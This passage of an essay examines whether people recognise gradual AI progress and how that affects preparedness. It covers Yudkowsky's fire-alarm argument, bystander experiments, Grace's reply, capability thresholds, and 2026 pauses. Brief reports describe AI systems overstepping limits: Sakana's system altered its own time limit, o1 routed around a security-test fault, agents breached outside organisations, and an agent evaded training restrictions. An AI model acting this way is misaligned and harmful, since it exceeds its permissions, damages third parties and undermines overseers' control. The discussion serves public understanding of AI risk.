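Halperin suggests looking at financial markets. He argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, inflation-adjusted interest rates should rise by about as much. These rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he attributes only part of the increase to AI investment, and Astra's release hardly affected them. However, an investor could accept that Astra is AGI and still expect companies to adopt it slowly.

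Some people who think AGI has arrived accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus helped to develop the well-educated-adult definition, yet responded to Huang with the ten tasks from his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism of the tasks is fair, since few well-educated adults could win a Nobel Prize. But Marcus had published them almost two years before Astra, so he used the stricter of his two published standards and didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra's success.

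Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman predicting that in a few years people will look back and date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. He may be right, but unlike a test fixed in advance, a date chosen in hindsight depends on what people mean by AGI when they choose it.

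## How recognition affects readiness

*Readiness* here means having safeguards, rules, plans and skills in place before a more capable AI system arrives. People who miss gradual progress in AI may fail to prepare for what it leads to. This claim is plausible, but it needs its own evidence because people also neglect dangers they have recognised.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky answered people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety. He said they were in effect waiting for an event that would make it clear to everyone that AGI was near, and he expected no such event.

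Yudkowsky's argument depends on an unusual account of what a fire alarm does. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. Yet people hesitate when they see smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. He thinks they hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear by creating *common knowledge*, which means that everyone has heard it and knows that the others have too.

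He thought AI would only ever produce ambiguous signs. AlphaGo's victory might have meant that AGI was closer, or only that Go was easier than people had believed, and someone could always argue for the second reading. Some leading researchers said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, which would leave almost no time to prepare. Others judged by how hard their daily work was, but researchers at the frontier always work on something hard.

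Yudkowsky also gave historical examples of people failing to foresee their own breakthroughs. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can't foresee it, others are even less likely to. These examples are selective, though. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

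The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) repeated the practical conclusion of Yudkowsky, who works there, that people can either act without an alarm or wait until it is too late to help much.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence about embarrassment comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in questionnaires in a small room while the researchers released white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror. Some participants were alone, some sat with two other participants, and some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their forms. Textbooks from Macmillan and Lumen Learning report the results.

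| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One participant and two passive actors | 10% (1 of 10 participants) |

If people in groups had behaved as they did alone, the chance that at least one of three would report the smoke would have been

$$1-(1-0.75)^3\approx 98\%$$

Gizmodo's *Watch People Try to Act Cool in a Room Filling With Smoke* reports that the researchers made the same calculation. Eight groups is a small sample, but even the upper end of the 95% interval around 38% is about 76%. People in groups also took longer to notice the smoke. Someone working alone looked up after about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' description of the nine participants who stayed with the actors for the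 full six minutes, "doggedly working" on their questionnaires.

One explanation is embarrassment. Another is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, while the others are calm for the same reason. Participants who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire but steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The difference matters for AI because clearer evidence would help people who misread the danger, but people who recognise it and don't want to look scared need someone to make it acceptable to react.

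Later research suggests that clear evidence makes a big difference. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined data from more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants. People generally helped less when others were present, but the effect was smaller when the danger was clear. In an earlier experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the shares were 44% and 40%.

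Groups can respond to obvious danger without an alarm, so Yudkowsky's argument depends less on psychology than on his prediction that signs of AGI will never be obvious.

### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, agreed that social pressure makes people less cautious but denied that they need a single event to free them from it.

She first objects that real fire alarms don't reliably work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also rang, but the participant who sat with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a high-visibility vest told them to go. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester. All ten were in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted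 to finish their meals despite the smoke.

Grace thinks alarms also help by waking people who are asleep and by providing evidence that doesn't depend on one person's sense of smell. In schools and offices, an authority has already decided that everyone must leave when the alarm rings, so leaving shows obedience rather than fear. None of this requires common knowledge, and much of it can happen gradually. Someone worried about AI in 2021 could already point to GPT-3, or to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

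She also looked for alarms in the history of other risks and found few. Scientists' concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few people and spread as others investigated. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest candidate for an alarm, had not led Japan to surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

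In her account, groups usually respond to danger through conversation. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something. If a second person agrees, the first can sound a little more worried, and someone gets up to look. Each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Once enough people have spoken, worrying can become a mark of belonging to a group, as it has with climate change. The smoke experiment covers only the first few minutes of this process, and only among strangers.

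Grace doubts that fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle, because she imagines she would also find it hard to leave a room full of people if $100 bills were falling outside the window. She calls people "groupstruck" when the presence of others holds them back for any reason. The experiment also doesn't prove that groups are generally too calm, because people on their own may worry too much.

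She therefore advises people to correct for social pressure and make it easier for others to voice concern, for example by discussing a worry in pairs before raising it with a large group. She advises against acting now regardless of the evidence on the assumption that no alarm will ever come. People can also build alarms, as they did with smoke detectors. They could choose a measurable level of AI ability in advance, agree on what to do when AI reaches it, and give someone the authority to insist that it be done.

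Events since then partly support both writers. Worry about AI became respectable without any single alarm, and by 2026 most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. But, as Yudkowsky had expected, people still disagreed about whether AGI was decades away or had already arrived.

### Alexander's argument about small steps

Scott Alexander, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), described how people get used to worrying behaviour in AI. His examples were a research system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, which tried to change the time limit when its experiments ran into it, and OpenAI's o1, which got around a fault in a security test by an unexpected route and obtained the answer it had been told to find.

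Both incidents were harmless and had mundane explanations, since each system had only pursued its assigned goal by the means available. But people had once expected an AI evading its restrictions to be a serious warning. Alexander worries that every such warning will first appear in a weak and slightly ridiculous form, and that by the time a more dangerous version appears, people will have accepted something almost as bad. This resembles baseline shift, except that what changes is people's idea of acceptable behaviour.

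Suppose people object only when an AI does something at least 3 points worse, on an invented scale, than anything they have already tolerated. Its behaviour could then become 20 points worse in ten steps of 2 points without provoking an objection. Someone who had decided beforehand to object at 10 points would have done so at the fifth step.

The mundane explanations may still be right. A person who treats every odd test result as a catastrophe will soon lose credibility. Alexander's two examples also don't show how often people dismiss warnings that later prove important.

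### Does information change what people want?

If recognising progress makes people prepare, telling them about it should affect their plans or the policies they support. Evidence on this is limited. The most direct test is a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Some participants read that human-level AI was forecast to emerge in one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group read no forecast.

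The forecasts had little effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses or their support for government measures such as retraining. By contrast, ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast worried people slightly more than the 2026 one.

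The experiment could have missed modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error for the difference between two of them on a yes-or-no question would be about 6 percentage points. A more basic problem is that many participants may not have believed the forecast, since those who read that human-level AI was two years away didn't expect to lose their jobs sooner. If they didn't believe it, the study shows that a short text doesn't make people recognise progress, but provides little evidence of what they would do if they did.

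In a larger experiment, researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's risks. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that reading about future catastrophes raised people's concern about them but didn't seem to distract from present problems such as bias, disinformation and job losses, which still worried people more. But the researchers measured worry, which may not lead people to prepare.

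The COVID-19 studies by Lammers and colleagues were more encouraging, since correcting people's misunderstanding of how the number of cases grows raised their support for social distancing. But in March 2020 the danger was immediate and people knew what distancing meant. Someone who accepts that AI is advancing quickly may not know which policy to support or which skill to learn.

Three registered experiments may fill some of the gaps. *Anticipating AI* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning, making it the most relevant of the three to personal plans. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* tests whether different kinds of information about AI affect people's use of it and their views on regulation and redistribution. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a Cornell University study, has a target of 1,500 participants, with 250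 in each main group. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a small change in policy support.

### How capability thresholds work

AI companies have built something like the alarm Grace suggested by setting *capability thresholds*. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or regulator says new safeguards are due. The developer tests a model, judges whether it has reached that level, and applies the safeguards if it has.

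Because ability rises smoothly, a developer that waits until a test shows a model at the threshold will act too late. The test may understate what the model can do, the model may improve before the next test, and safeguards take time to build. If a test can be wrong by $e$ points, ability rises by $r$ points a month, tests are $m$ months apart and safeguards take $L$ months, the developer needs a margin of

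$$M=e+r\,(m+L)$$

and should start work once the measured score is within $M$ of the threshold. Companies don't set their thresholds on Epoch's ECI, but its scale can serve as an illustration. With an error of 3 points, progress of 1.25 points a month, tests every two months and four months to build safeguards, the margin is 10.5 points. If progress doubles in speed, the margin rises to 18. A developer who fails to notice an acceleration will therefore start too late even with a well-chosen threshold.

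An ordinary test can also understate what a model can do by a large margin. OpenAI nearly tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games by changing two settings.

Developers sometimes act when they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level. This changes what they have to prove. Let $C$ be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and $H$ the harm from lacking necessary ones. If safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth having when the probability $p$ that the model has reached the level satisfies

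$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If going without needed safeguards would do 19 times as much harm as applying unneeded ones, a 5% chance that a model needs them is enough to justify applying them. A developer can therefore be right to apply safeguards to a model that probably doesn't need them.

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes that treatment as a precaution. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path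 to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later, with tighter limits on its cyber abilities.

Someone who followed only these ratings would have seen two sudden changes in seven months, although the models had improved continuously. An alarm should change suddenly like this so that people know when to act, but these ratings don't show how close a model is to the next level. The company also sets the levels, runs many of the tests and decides what to do when a model reaches a level. It can also drop a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

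A company can also recognise a danger and change what it has promised to do about it. Anthropic replaced its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. Anthropic's staff expect faster progress than almost anyone, so a failure to see progress can't explain the change. Competition is a better explanation, since a company that stops alone may fall behind without making the world much safer.

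### Trends and incidents in 2026

In February and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published evidence that AI's cyber abilities were rising quickly. The largest pauses in training came only after AI agents had attacked real organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February and May | The UK AI Security Institute publishes rising cyber trends |
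| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests, some as early as April |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets around restrictions during training |
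| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models |

The sequence suggests that incidents prompt action more effectively than trends do. An incident has a victim and a date, and someone has to explain it. It also resembles the clear emergencies in which bystanders help even when others are present. Alexander's prediction did badly here, because people didn't dismiss the July attack.

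But the comparison has several confounds. OpenAI learned from the July attack that particular safeguards had failed, which it couldn't have learned from a trend, so it was reasonable to respond more strongly. The models were also improving throughout. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it had both a recent incident and a new assessment of the model's abilities to consider. Publicity and the threat of investigation may also have mattered. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the incidents, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

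The sequence may also leave out less visible responses. A company that hires more security staff after reading a trend report won't make the news the way one that stops training will. The institute's reports may have influenced governments or companies in ways the table doesn't show.

Companies sometimes act before an incident occurs. OpenAI applied its High safeguards in February because of what a model might be able to do, five months before the Hugging Face attack. Some incidents also get no prompt response because nobody has detected them yet. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the company disclosed them only at the end of July.

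The responses to the incidents were also limited. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In November a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched the highest score on Epoch's index. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. The incidents may have led to better safeguards, which would matter more than a few weeks' delay, but the dates of the pauses can't show whether they did.

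### The case that there is time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society does not have to keep pace with every gain in AI capability. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's full economic effects to take decades.

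"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital can't rely on a diagnostic system just because it did well on a benchmark.

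If they are right, a hospital manager who fails to notice a year of progress has lost little, because the effects on patients depend on tests, rules and training that take much longer. Past forecasts give this view some support. Radiologists still had jobs long after Hinton expected software to outperform them, and forecasters who predicted no large effect on GDP by now were correct. Experts with similar views of AI's progress still differ widely on its economic effects.

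However, some uses have spread quickly. The revenue of leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in 2025, far faster than most forecasters expected. Slow adoption also offers little protection from people who ignore the rules, since a criminal doesn't need approval to change methods as a hospital does. The July attack began during an AI company's own testing, before any customer had adopted the system.

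Narayanan and Kapoor address misuse by pointing out that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and fix security faults before attackers exploit them. They recommend building *resilience*, the ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause, over trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. Whether defenders keep up depends on how quickly they adopt new tools, so slow adoption could be a weakness as well as a protection.

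### False alarms and incomplete evidence

Preparing for something that doesn't happen also has drawbacks. Unnecessary safeguards can delay useful products, and a rule based on a mistaken forecast may be hard to repeal. False alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning.

The rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one model in 20 reaches a dangerous level, and a test flags 95% of those models but also 20% of the others. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag 190, so four out of five alarms would be false. The test could still be worthwhile if each alarm led only to a closer examination, but if each one stopped a company's work for months, people would soon look for reasons to ignore the alarms.

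The *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on early evidence, they may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, particularly if AI abilities rise suddenly. The report says governments can make this choice easier by agreeing in advance on evidence that would trigger particular measures, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

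Both approaches still require someone to use judgement, either to choose the trigger or to decide how much proof of safety is enough. But people can prepare in stages. A government might begin by requiring companies to report serious incidents, which costs little and provides better evidence for deciding on stricter measures later.

### What else readiness requires

Latané and Darley later divided a bystander's response to an emergency into five stages, according to Lumen Learning's textbook. Recognition covers only the first two, which are noticing the event and interpreting it as an emergency. The person then has to accept responsibility, know how to help, and actually help.

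Suppose each of the five stages independently succeeds 80% of the time. A person would then act in about 33% of emergencies. If recognition were perfect, so that the first two stages always succeeded, the figure would rise only to 51%.

The later stages are difficult in AI too. Responsibility is divided among competing companies and governments that may expect each other to act first. In the seizure experiment that Darley and Latané ran alongside the smoke study, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The participants couldn't see one another, so they couldn't take anyone's calm as reassurance. An AI company has an extra reason not to act, because it could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

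Another obstacle is not knowing how to respond. A company may recognise that its model is dangerous before anyone has invented a reliable safeguard. A worker may accept that AI will change her job without knowing what to study. Better information about capabilities wouldn't solve either problem.

People can also be ready for AI progress without recognising it. A hospital that keeps backups, repairs known security faults and practises working without its computers is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, even if its managers think AI has hardly improved since 2023. They may have taken those steps to guard against ordinary criminals. Such preparation works best against dangers that resemble familiar ones, and it would do less to prepare the hospital for an AI system that could take over much of its staff's work.
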